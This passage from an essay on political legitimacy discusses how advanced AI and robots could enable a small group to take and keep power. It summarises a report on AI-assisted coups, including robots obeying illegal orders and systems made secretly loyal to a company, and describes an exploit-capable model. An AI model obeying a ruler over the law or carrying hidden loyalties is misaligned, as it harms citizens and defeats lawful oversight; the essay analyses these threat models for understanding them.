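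People use a recognised appointment to judge whom others will obey, so it can influence even officials who don't care about the procedure, as Karki's appointment probably did in Nepal. Some of the first people to obey do so because they sincerely believe the appointment is legitimate. Legitimacy therefore has a real but limited effect, since neither recognition nor belief will save a government once everyone expects it to lose.

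### What if machines replace the guards?

Hume's argument fails if the emperor's guards are machines. In a 2025 report for Forethought, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI could replace the soldiers, civil servants and workers on whom even dictators now rely. Strikes and civil disobedience might then achieve nothing, and a ruler who took power in a coup could eventually replace even the people who helped.

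The argument depends on AI far more capable than today's. The systems would have to outperform the best human experts at tasks such as military planning and public administration, and control robots that could fully replace soldiers and manual workers. The report cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs about $18 an hour to run, which might fall below $1 with mass production. Even at that price, the robot would have to be able to search a house or arrest someone who resisted.

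Armies and governments would also have to use these systems in place of people, and the systems would have to obey one person or a small group even when that meant breaking the law. Davidson and colleagues don't expect such loyalty by default, because people will press for AI that follows the law. But they describe how an army rushing to match a rival could buy robots trained to follow both the law and the head of state, with no rule for which comes first. These robots might obey an illegal order to arrest members of parliament, which a human soldier might refuse.

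Someone has to approve the robots while the soldiers are still human. A president can buy them with public money and tell generals to accept them. The twelve can't do that unless they hold office. The report therefore considers heads of state, military officials and leaders of the most advanced AI projects the most likely to attempt a coup. A company that builds the robots could try to make them secretly loyal to itself, and other people might be able to hack them, but both routes depend on an army having installed the robots. Legitimacy could therefore help a ruler obtain robots that make legitimacy less necessary.

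AI could weaken the constraint long before it replaced every soldier. In the town with 1,000 shops, suppose AI cuts the cost of making a reluctant shopkeeper pay from 60 to 6. A council that nobody supports now spends 6,000 and keeps 94,000, which is what the popular council used to keep. The popular council would now keep 99,400, so willing taxpayers save it 5,400 instead of 54,000. A council could do this without robots by automatically finding unpaid tax and taking the money from people's accounts, as long as banks follow its instructions.

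### Who could still refuse?

Some human officials would remain important even after much of the work was automated. If ten technicians maintained a robot police force, each could do more damage by refusing to work than a single constable can now. A ruler would have a strong reason to automate those jobs too, but until then would have to keep all ten loyal. The twelve would also depend on one another. If one of them controlled the robots, the other eleven would have to hope that their colleague didn't decide to rule alone.

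Ordinary citizens would lose much of their influence over a ruler whose machines produced enough food, goods and weapons, because the ruler would not need their labour or taxes and would have less to fear from a strike. They could still think the ruler illegitimate, but their opinion would constrain the ruler only if they could hide, leave, commit sabotage or get outside help.

Suppliers and foreign governments would probably keep more leverage over the new rulers than people at home would. A small country's robots may need imported chips and spare parts, and a neighbour with its own army doesn't have to accept the new rulers' passports or borders. This protection is weaker if the coup happens in the country that leads in AI. Davidson and colleagues think such a country might become so dominant that its new rulers could effectively control the rest of the world. Foreign recognition would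 then matter as little as recognition at home.

### The argument in 2026

Claude Mythos, a model that the AI company Anthropic considered too dangerous for public release in 2026, made it more plausible that a small group could disrupt a power grid or a payment system at a critical moment with fewer skilled helpers. The model could find and exploit software flaws by itself, and in tests by the UK's AI Security Institute it could carry out multi-stage attacks. Other developers will probably build similar models, and some may eventually make them freely available.

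Disrupting a country is much easier than governing it, though. A group that switched off a city's electricity could frighten people and perhaps stop officials from coordinating a response, but people would not owe it taxes as a result. Mythos is also software, and no army has yet replaced its soldiers with machines that such a model could take over. Mythos therefore strengthens the case that a few people could aid a coup, but adds little to the case that they could then rule without human cooperation.

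Defenders can use the same abilities. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave selected partners, including Apple, Google and JP Morgan Chase, access to Mythos to find and repair flaws before attackers had a comparable model. If the partners repair enough flaws in time, a small group will find it harder to cause the kind of disruption a coup might need.

However, this arrangement let one company decide who could protect themselves first. Anthropic had this power because it had built the model, much as Weber's big bank had power over smaller ones, but there were no agreed public rules for choosing whom to include. A government that Anthropic left out would have good reason to ask who had given the company that right. For now, that government can ask a court to intervene or send officials to the company's offices, and it too has to rely on people to carry out those orders.
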